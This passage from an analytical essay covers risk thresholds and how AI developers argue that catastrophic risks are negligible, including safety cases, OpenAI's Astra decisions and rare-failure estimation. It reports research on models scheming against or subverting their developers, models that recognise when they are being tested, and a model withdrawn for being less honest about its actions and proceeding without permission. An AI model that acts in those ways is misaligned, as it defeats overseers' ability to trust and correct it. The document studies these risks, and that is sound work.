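Risk regulators have a similar rule, called the de minimis principle, that decision-makers should ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish ignoring a risk in this way from tolerating it, because a regulator removes a de minimis risk before weighing anything.

Supporters disagree about which risks qualify. Their proposals include:

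- **Risks no greater than natural ones of the same kind.** This fails because some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious, and many artificial risks have no natural counterpart.
- **Risks whose effects nobody could detect afterwards.** Suppose a substance raises the risk of death for 1,000 people by half a percentage point. If they were otherwise safe, investigators can trace all five deaths to it. If 10% of them would have died anyway, the five extra deaths disappear among about 100 others, but just as many people have died.
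- **Risks below a definite probability, such as one in a million.** It is hard to explain why someone should ignore a risk of 1.0 × 10^-6 but not one of 1.00001 × 10^-6.
- **Risks below a vague probability.** The philosopher Martin Peterson prefers this version. It explains why people disagree about borderline cases, but it doesn't say where the borderline is.
- **Risks whose probability multiplied by their severity is small.** This version does at least take the stakes into account.

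Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that any such limit must also depend on how many people are exposed, as Borel's scale did.

A newer version of the de minimis principle uses abnormality instead of probability to decide which outcomes to ignore. Winning a lottery, for example, is very improbable but not abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections to this approach in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* Martin Smith, who invented the approach, answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and outlines ways to modify it. The approach needs a record of normal behaviour, which the first release of a new AI model lacks.

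### When the worse option wins

A rule that ignores small risks completely can also fail in simple choices. Suppose a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the probability that such a child will use the playground is below the threshold, the rule treats the paints as equally good. Lundgren and Stefánsson think this is obviously wrong, because the paint without the chemical is never worse and is better if such a child uses the playground. The rule would also let a company skip a safety measure that costs nothing.

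One response is to use tiny probabilities only to break ties, which would lead the committee to choose the safer paint. Kosonen shows that this doesn't always work. In the following example, someone draws a number from 1 to 100, and the rule ignores any prize with a probability below 3%.

| Number drawn | Option A pays | Option B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | $100 | $100 |
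| 52 to 100 | nothing | nothing |

B always pays at least as much as A, and it pays more if the number is 50. But the $100 prize has a probability of 1% under A and 2% under B, so an agent following the rule ignores it in both. Under A, 50 of the remaining 99 numbers pay $10, for an average of about $5.05. Under B, 49 of the remaining 98 do, for an average of exactly $5. The rule therefore ranks A strictly above B, so a tie-breaker would not change the result.

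### One risk, a thousand scenarios

The result also depends on how analysts divide the possible outcomes. Suppose an AI model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the threshold is one in a million. Analysts can describe the catastrophe as one event or split it into many equally likely scenarios that cannot happen together.

| Number of scenarios | Probability of each | Risk that the analysts count |
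|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| 50 | 2 × 10^-6 | 10^-4 |
| 1,000 | 10^-7 | 0 |

In the last row, a risk 100 times the threshold is no longer counted, although the model is the same. This can happen even when analysts are honest, because a more thorough analysis usually distinguishes more scenarios. The company with the most careful analysts could therefore report the lowest risk. Farmer's line had the same weakness when analysts listed the two halves of a pipe separately.

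The problem is worst when outcomes vary continuously. If the damage could be any amount between zero and a trillion dollars, each exact amount may have a probability of zero, and an agent following the rule would ignore them all.

Kosonen considers grouping outcomes by how good or bad they are. If all 1,000 scenarios would do equal harm, they count as a single outcome with a probability of 10^-4. But if one would kill 20,001 people, another 20,002 and so on, they again count as 1,000 separate outcomes, and the whole risk is ignored.

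### Starting from the worst outcome

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better repair, called tail discounting. For each bad outcome, analysts calculate the probability that things will turn out at least that badly. They ignore the outcome only if this combined probability is below the threshold, and even then they use it to break ties. They treat extremely good outcomes the same way.

If the 1,000 scenarios differ in severity, the nine worst have a combined probability of 9 × 10^-7, so the analysts ignore them. They still count the other 991, which have a combined probability of 9.91 × 10^-5. Dividing the scenarios more finely no longer makes the risk disappear.

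Kosonen discusses a related rule that keeps the worst outcomes but treats them as no worse than the worst outcome that passes the threshold. All 1,000 scenarios would then count, but nine would be treated as less severe than they are.

Both rules remove or reduce the weight of the outcomes that should matter most in a safety case for a powerful AI model. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people and a one in ten million chance of killing all eight billion. The first contributes one expected death and the second contributes 800. With a threshold of one in a million, either rule gives a total of about one expected death.

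Tail discounting can also rank options absurdly. With the same threshold, it ranks a 0.9 in a million chance of killing everyone as better than a 1.1 in a million chance of killing ten people, because it ignores the first and counts the second. Beckstead and Thomas, who formulate the rule to assess threshold views fairly, conclude that it leads to an especially implausible kind of timidity.

Kosonen finds that these repairs avoid the earlier dominance problems but leave people open to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either brings back the extreme gambles it was meant to prevent or makes preferences circular. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

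### Applying the threshold to a whole policy

Another repair applies the threshold to a whole series of choices. Kosonen reports that Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith both answer some objections by saying that people should judge similar choices together. In her example, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air above a crowd. Everyone enjoys the noise, and the chance that the falling bullet will hit any particular person is negligible. A rule that considers each person separately would therefore permit the shot, even though the bullet will probably hit somebody.

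Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this into a dilemma. If regulators apply the threshold locally, they may approve something that is almost certain to kill someone, such as a chemical that gives each of eight million people a one in a million chance of dying. The chance that it kills at least one of them is 99.97%. If regulators apply the threshold globally, to the whole population over time, they must also predict which other chemicals people will introduce later, which nobody can do. Ignoring small risks is attractive in practice mainly because it saves work, but applying the threshold globally takes more work than an ordinary analysis.

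Releases of AI models raise the same difficulty. Suppose each release has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the threshold for all releases together is one in a million. The combined risk of ten releases is just below the threshold, but an eleventh raises it above, so the risk from all eleven then counts. If eleven companies each plan one release, each can truthfully say that its own risk is below the threshold.

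The dilemma is less damaging if someone first sets the total acceptable probability and divides it into shares, as aviation regulators did when they split 10^-7 among 100 failure conditions. An engineer then only has to check one failure condition against its share. But somebody must still choose the total, decide the number of shares and make sure nobody creates more. No one currently does this for all AI developers together.

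### A threshold that depends on the stakes

Someone deciding whether to take a particular precaution can derive a threshold from expected utility instead of choosing one. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L that otherwise has probability p. On average it saves p × L, so it is worth its cost if p × L is greater than C. The threshold is therefore

p* = C / L.

Suppose the precaution costs $1 billion and the loss is the death of all eight billion people. If each life is worth $10 million, the loss is $8 × 10^16, and

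p* = 10^9 / (8 × 10^16) = 1.25 × 10^-8, or one in 80 million.

The precaution is worth buying if the probability is above this threshold; otherwise, the money could do more good elsewhere. The threshold depends on the precaution, so a failure may be probable enough to justify spending $1 million but not $1 billion.

The formula assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1.25 × 10^-7. The probability in the formula must also cover every scenario that the precaution would prevent. If it would prevent 1,000 scenarios with a probability of 10^-10 each, their total of 10^-7 is eight times the original threshold, although each scenario is far below it.

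The same formula can justify leaving some failures out of the analysis altogether. If studying a failure would cost $100,000 and would prevent it at no further cost, the study isn't worth its price when the failure's probability is below 1.25 × 10^-12. An agent can then ignore the risk to save effort, without assuming that the risk is zero.

The next table shows the threshold for a $1 billion precaution as the loss grows.

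| Loss | Value at $10 million per life | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | $10^11 | 1 in 100 |
| Everyone alive | $8 × 10^16 | 1 in 80 million |
| 10^52 future people, a figure used by some writers on the far future | $10^59 | 10^-50 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 |

The third row reaches Borel's cosmic limit. In the last row, no possibility is improbable enough to ignore.

The formula then stops being useful, because precautions have risks of their own. Delaying a careful company's model might, for instance, let a careless competitor release one first. If the delay has a probability q of causing the same loss, it is worthwhile only when (p − q) × L is greater than C. When L is enormous, the decision depends almost entirely on which of the two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody may be able to tell. When L is infinite, both options have an infinite expected loss, so the formula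 can't compare them.

One way to keep the threshold from falling to zero is to assume a limit to how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Also, if the limit were set at the death of everyone now alive, a catastrophe that killed them and prevented all future generations would count as no worse than one that only killed them.

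### Price on who must prove what

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price explains the idea behind the formula: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Neyman had likewise wanted the choice of a statistical test to reflect how serious each kind of mistake would be. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

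He was responding to a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with present harms. Price thinks that both deserve attention. He argues that someone who wants to dismiss the possibility of an AI disaster must be extremely sure, because being wrong would do so much harm, while someone who wants to take it seriously needs much less evidence. He doesn't claim that such a disaster will happen.

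Price suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark, with roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. He calls this rate a very crude upper bound on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. His own principle implies a much lower number. If a serious accident kills 150 people, a rate of one in ten million flights means 0.000015 expected deaths per flight. A one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. The probability would have to be about one in 500 trillion to match the expected deaths of one flight.

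Price acknowledges that his principle might seem to forbid almost anything, as in Pascal's mugging. He replies that people should rely on the expertise of those giving the warning, and that the objection hardly applies to AI because the probabilities experts claim are "very far from tiny". This is a good reply if there is evidence for those probabilities, but without evidence a high estimate is no more credible than the stranger's promise to Pascal.

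### Thorstad on probabilities without evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to a common defense of strong claims about the far future. When critics call such a claim implausible and poorly supported, its defenders sometimes reply that it must have at least a 1% chance of being true. A 1% chance is all their argument needs if the stakes are high enough. Thorstad complains that they chose the number without offering any new evidence.

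His first argument is that anyone can invent an extreme future to support a decision. He imagines one in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. That would be terrible, but he would give it a probability below 10^-100. Someone else could invent an equally extreme future that supports the opposite decision. Only evidence about how plausible these futures are can help anyone decide between them.

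He also points out that most detailed claims about the future must have very low probabilities, because they contradict each other. If no two of a million claims can both be true, at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more. Combining claims reduces the probability further. Eight independent claims with a 1% chance each have a 10^-16 probability of all being true, below even Monton's threshold.

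Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. That is 800 times the stakes formula's threshold of one in 80 million, so the spending would be easily worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if the true chance were 1,000 times smaller, and we can't use the formula to determine which probability is right.

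The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whose argument Thorstad criticises, replied that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He thinks Thorstad cannot simply assume that his own starting point is correct and demand that everyone else argue against it. Chappell also warns that refusing to put a number on a possibility effectively gives it no weight. He adds that people don't expect their house to burn down but still find a fire probable enough to insure against.

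Thorstad's argument is most convincing for detailed stories. A story in which a particular model helps a particular group make a particular virus combines many claims, so its probability should start very low. But the claim that some AI system will cause a catastrophe in some way covers a huge number of such stories. Someone who dismisses them one by one makes the same mistake as the analysts with 1,000 scenarios.

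His demand for evidence applies to safety cases too. A developer who says that the chance of any catastrophe is below one in 80 million is making a strong claim about every one of those stories, including the ones nobody has thought of.

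## 2023 to 2026: how AI developers decide that a risk is ruled out

AI developers publish safety policies, but they rarely publish a probability of catastrophe, let alone one as low as one in 80 million. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an American organisation that tests AI models. Every policy in the survey's first edition used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires further safeguards. If a model is below a threshold, the developer in effect treats the corresponding catastrophe as ruled out.

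### Arguing that the model cannot do it

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make for a model's safety into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would stop it, that the model would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Most early safety cases relied on the first, called the inability argument.

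An inability argument starts from the harm. For a cyberattack, the developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker and, for each one, chooses a test task that should be easier than the real attack, such as finding a flaw in a small practice program. The developer then gives the model good tools and instructions so that it performs as well as it can. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it would fail at the real attack too.

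Inability arguments are attractive because nobody needs to know what the model or its users want. A model that can't find a flaw can't exploit it. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, applied the idea to a more difficult danger, an AI system that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The developer could argue that the model is unable to scheme, or that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming. If neither holds, the developer has to show that controls would stop a model actively trying to get round them. Balesni and colleagues conceded that many of the assumptions behind these arguments had not yet been confidently met.

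Inability arguments also hold only temporarily, because each new generation of models passes tests that the previous one failed. Once a model can do the dangerous task, the developer has to rely on controls or on the model's good behaviour.

### Where the probability comes in

Even when a model fails every test of a task, there is still some probability that it can do it. Suppose a model fails a task 100 times out of 100. The 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

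The other steps bring in probabilities of a different sort. The argument needs the list of dangerous uses to be complete and the test tasks to be easier than the real ones. It also needs the testers to have drawn out the model's full ability, and it needs later improvements by users to stay within the margin the developer allowed. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of these four assumptions and considers them independent. She should then be 81% sure that all of them hold. If she also thinks that a failed assumption would leave a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, argument error alone contributes

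0.19 × 0.01 ≈ 0.002, or about one in 500 per year.

To meet the limit of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, she would have to believe that the chance of catastrophe after a failed assumption is below about one in two million. Perhaps she can defend that for a weak model, since people had found few ways to do great harm with one. It is much harder to defend for a model close to the threshold, because if the assumption is wrong, the model probably has the dangerous ability.

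*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a later sketch, proposes training a model for honesty by having it argue against an opponent, and then claiming that the trained model is "mostly honest". One of its four key claims is that the model will work in a setting that tolerates some errors. This condition is reasonable for an assistant whose mistakes are small and get corrected, but it fails where a single error could be catastrophic. The developer then needs another argument to rule out that error.

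### The objection from safety engineering

AI researchers justified adopting safety cases by pointing to the method's success in dangerous industries. That record supports only the method those industries used. In a critique published in March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI researchers borrow the name but leave out the techniques, the industrial record no longer supports their approach.

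Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In most of them, developers assess a finished model and justify its release on the grounds that testers found nothing seriously wrong. Aerospace engineers consider a system safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and crash-free tests are only one part of the argument. An AI developer working this way would identify the hazards before training, decide how much risk was acceptable, and change the training data or method if necessary. The developer would build the safety case alongside the model and keep using it until the model was withdrawn.

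Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", where a safety case becomes paperwork that confirms a decision already made. They see a similar worry in the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. But gathering evidence about risks is most of a safety engineer's work on a safety case.

The critique matters for thresholds because a developer who tests a model first and then calls it "safe enough" can adjust the acceptable level of risk to fit the results, even without meaning to. An engineer can prevent this by setting the level before testing begins.

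It is less clear whether the older methods can work for highly capable AI. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among the safety researchers at York, where Feakins and colleagues also work, explains that engineers begin by defining the system's boundary and the conditions in which people will use it. They usually consider intended use and leave out hostile use. Long doubts that anyone knows how to take these steps for a highly capable AI system without first solving open scientific problems. A general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses, and a safety case that left out hostile users would miss a large part of the danger. The engineers are probably right about what a proper safety case contains, but developers may not yet be able to write one for these systems.

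### Limits on risk and limits on ability

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues asked whether AI companies should set limits on risk itself. Their risk thresholds set the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size, which makes them tolerability thresholds. For example, a company might decide that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01%. They point out that a company that releases a model accepts some such increase, whether or not it has worked out how much.

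They think risk thresholds are better in principle because the public cares about risk, and a capability is only a rough guide to it. A model may know a great deal about viruses and still add little risk if nobody dangerous has access to it, and two capability thresholds that look equally strict may allow very different amounts of harm. A limit on risk also lets a company spend its safety budget consistently across threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

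The company has to estimate the risk, which is hard because there are few past incidents to learn from, nobody understands well why models fail, and the company knows its model but governments know more about who might want to misuse it. A hard limit would also reward low estimates, and an uncertain estimate is easy to push down. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds "inform" decisions rather than determine them. A company would use them mainly to set its capability thresholds, then rely on those day to day, because tests of ability are much more reliable than estimates of risk.

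In an invented example, 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. A regulator allows AI to add at most one success per 1,000 years. The model may then raise each group's chance by at most one in 20,000, a 50% increase. Experts would have to judge which test results correspond to that increase, and the company would set its capability threshold there.

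If there are really 200 such groups, the permitted improvement is 5% instead of 50%, and the company has set its threshold far too high. Using risk to set capability thresholds still depends on this unreliable estimate, but people make it once, before a particular release is at stake, and outsiders can examine it. Koessler and colleagues looked at the companies' own methods and found that most companies asked only whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that was. Thresholds set this way can be stricter than they need to be, and nobody can say how much risk they allow.

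They do not propose a number. Existing limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people offer little guidance, since the probability regulators accept ranges from one in a million per year for dangerous goods in Britain to one in 100 billion for certain installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative figure of one in ten million would be acceptable under the British rule but not in Switzerland, where the authority considers even one in a billion unacceptable.

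A company must also decide how many kinds of accident one limit covers, as aviation regulators did, and what to compare its model with. These choices can affect how strict a threshold is as much as the number does. If companies count only the risk that their models add to what competitors' models already make possible, each can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the others.

### Are the probabilities worth anything?

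Koessler and colleagues hope that estimates of AI risk will improve. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that the estimates can improve, at least for human extinction. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. No past event is similar to extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are no help in predicting whether people would lose control of a superhuman AI. A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.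 Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Their evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other.

| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts | Forecasting experts |
|---|---|---|
| High estimate (75th percentile) | 12% | 1% |
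| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Low estimate (25th percentile) | 0.25% | close to zero |

Few participants changed their minds. The stated reasons were mostly speculation about what a powerful AI might do, with no quantitative model behind it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's record, however good, can show skill at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The second overstates every risk smaller than that, some of them enormously. Under a common scoring rule, it would still take about a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score. This figure assumes that the two forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, luck affects both scores alike and mostly cancels out, so roughly 100,000 forecasts might be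 enough, which is still far more than anyone could make about events of this kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this argument against people who give high probabilities of extinction. It also applies to a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten million, since nobody could check the developer's record either. The median forecast of the tournament's forecasting experts was a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about one in 20,000 per year. That is some 500 times Buhl and colleagues' limit, although the forecast covers all AI systems together, while the limit covers one model and a much smaller catastrophe.

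The best reply is Price's general point about rough probabilities, that people still have to decide. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies already decide implicitly how much risk to accept each time they release a model. A government that permits the release does the same. Refusing to state the accepted risk as a number makes the judgement harder to criticise but no better informed.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. They object to governments restricting people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of models, on the basis of a number that nobody can justify to the people affected. A safety case falls between the two, because a company writes it but people who had no part in the decision bear the risk. If a restriction needs a justification that reasonable people could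 accept, it seems fair to require the same for a release that might kill them.

One practical way to narrow the dispute is to split a biological attack into stages, such as acquiring the material and releasing it, and ask different assessors about each, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. Some stages have a history to study, even though the whole catastrophe does not. The estimates for the other stages will still be guesses, but readers can see which estimates those are.

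### A constant and a code

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an extremely powerful AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who supposedly set a limit of three in a million on the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark estimated that the Compton constant for a race to build such AI systems was above 90%, roughly 300,000 times Compton's limit.

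His group based its reasoning on games in which a weaker AI tries to supervise a stronger one. With a skill gap at which the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%, the supervisor won about 52% of the time in debates and between 9% and 14% in three other games. These are useful measurements of supervision under artificial conditions, but using them to estimate the risk of a global catastrophe requires assumptions about how companies would build and use the systems, and the estimate depends mostly on those assumptions. The proposal is also for a calculation and includes no threshold, so a company that complied would still have to decide what result was low enough.

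European law sets no numerical probability threshold. Koessler and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act requires measures against the risks of the most capable general-purpose models to be proportionate and to take account of the "severity and probability" of those risks. The code of practice implementing the Act, published in July 2025, asks each company that signs it to define in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company normally sets measurable risk tiers for each type of danger, based on what the model can do, and may add probability estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company must also leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards, and it may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

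The code therefore requires each company to set a limit on acceptable risk but lets the company choose that limit. This avoids false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly criticize. But two companies can follow the code with very different tolerances, and without probabilities a regulator would struggle to tell which accepts more risk.

### "Cannot rule out" and "very low"

Developers have no numerical threshold to meet, so they describe their conclusions in words. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes a High level of capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, from a Critical level, which could open new ones. Models that reach either level need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

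| Who | Standard in words | Number given with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | "unlikely to cause significant harm" | None |
| Buhl and colleagues | "safe enough to deploy" | One in ten million per year, as an illustration |
| Balesni and colleagues | "unlikely to cause catastrophic outcomes" | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None |
| EU code of practice | risks are "acceptable" | None |

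In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks. In a post that month, OpenAI wrote that Astra models "may have" such a capability and that it was therefore applying its strictest security to them. Many training and testing jobs stopped until engineers could move them to better protected systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models act as their developers intend.

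This is Cournot's principle in reverse, because OpenAI treated an unproven ability as if the model had it. Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model, since no test brings the probability of a hidden ability to zero. OpenAI must have had in mind some level of doubt at which precautions become necessary, but it did not state that level. Repeated failures by skilled testers with good tools would have counted against the ability, while a single convincing success would have established it. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

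In a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage human efforts to control them, Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". This phrase describes a probability, whereas OpenAI's described the state of the evidence. By adding "not completely negligible", Anthropic also indicates that it still counts the risk and is tolerating it.

Verbal ratings such as "very low" make it unclear what evidence would change them. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in 10,000 and another one in ten million, and both could still accept the rating after new evidence made the risk 100 times greater. If a developer rates the risk of one model "very low" and that of the next "low", the second model may be more dangerous, it may be equally safe but harder to examine, or the developer may have become more cautious in its wording. Readers need to know which, because a more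 dangerous model needs better training, while a model that is harder to examine needs better tests. Even a rough range with a unit, such as between one in 10,000 and one in a million per year of use, would help to distinguish these cases.

Developers sometimes compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to proceed without asking permission. Such a comparison is much easier to support than a probability, because developers can run the same tests on both models and see which does worse, but it does not show whether the earlier model was safe enough.

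### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's September 2026 paper on its plans for safety cases centrally demands structured safety documents before any further frontier training by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. This demand also contains no probability, and the paper concentrates on who has to convince whom. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's (卜) report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. After the training team has written its case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and independently assesses the risk in a dissenting report. The training team must answer this report before the case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause all training that depends on that case.

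These rules put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as a safety case should, and the dissenting report resembles the hostile review that Kent recommended for collider experiments. The rules don't specify how much doubt justifies a senior leader's veto. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines do call for "blocking thresholds" on how often models recognise that they are being tested, and that they cover training by reinforcement learning but not deployment.

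OpenAI's monitoring has a more definite rule. When an alert suggests that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, Help Net Security reports. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so nobody has to estimate a probability under pressure. The rule works because a pause causes little disruption and somebody can resolve the doubt soon afterwards. A doubt about a whole model may last for months, and a pause would be more disruptive because competitors would carry on.

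By November OpenAI had extended its account to cover deployment. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. At each stage, the company and its own oversight bodies decide whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and reach.

That month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to check parts of the answer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, listed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that models do not do so under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it in internal use, and that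 monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One clear counterexample would refute any of the first three. If the assessors find none, they will have a clean record of limited length, with the usual limits of such records. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that they will have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that shifting the burden of proof will not be enough. He considers a scheme in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let work continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously "with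 a stamp of approval". He also objects that a review before deployment comes dangerously late and does not address dangers such as the theft of a company's research.

If he is right about the state of knowledge, a strict auditor should reject every case for such a model, and the scheme would amount to a ban until the science improves. Westover predicts that auditors will not be strict. A numerical threshold agreed in advance would make a lenient decision more visible, but only if auditors could estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the threshold, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can do.

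OpenAI's leaders have since proposed industry-wide standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity is precise, and a company can track it throughout training, but it measures dangerous abilities less directly than a test of hacking or virology does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

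## 2024 to 2026: estimating AI failures that have not been seen

Developers who call a risk "very low" could give a number instead only if they had a way to estimate the risk. Testing alone is not enough, because a model that passes n tests without a failure could still have a failure probability of about 3/n, and a popular model handles far more requests than anyone can test. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are therefore likely to become prominent once the public uses a model. Since 2024, researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of such events without waiting for them to happen.

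### Making the failure common

One approach is to make the failure common and then correct for having done so, which statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose a model fails only on requests that contain a certain word, and one request in a million contains it. Testers put the word into half of their 1,000 test requests and count 200 failures. The word is 500,000 times as common in the tests as in use, so each failure counts for only 1/500,000. The estimated failure probability is

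200/1,000 × 1/500,000 = 4 × 10^-7, or one in 2.5 million.

A thousand tests produced an estimate that would have taken millions of ordinary tests. But the testers had to suspect the word that triggered the failures. If they had planted a different word, they would probably have seen no failures and estimated the probability at zero.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such estimates on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They used a harmless event as the "failure", which occurred whenever a model continued a random text with one particular token (a word or part of a word). They used eight kinds of text, such as Python code and Spanish, and chose 256 target tokens for each. Every target was the model's top choice for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton knew these probabilities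 because they had run each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs. In that many runs, ordinary sampling has a 0.007% chance of producing a one-in-a-billion token even once. One version of importance sampling raised the probability of each input token separately, according to how strongly that token pushed the model towards the target. Another replaced one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens. The first, simpler version did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in a larger model.

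There are failures that no such search will find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But we can easily estimate how often the code should appear by treating all codes as equally likely.

### Extrapolating from the model's internal state

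Wu and Hilton therefore also tested a method that does not need an example of the failure. Just before choosing a token, each of these models computes a list of 512 numbers, called activations, that determine the choice. The method records these lists for many random inputs and splits each list into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines the first part of each list with the second part of every other list, which turns 65,536 recorded lists into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial lists that would produce the target token.

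The method's weakness is that it treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, although it completely determines the square. The same kind of independence assumption failed for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs.

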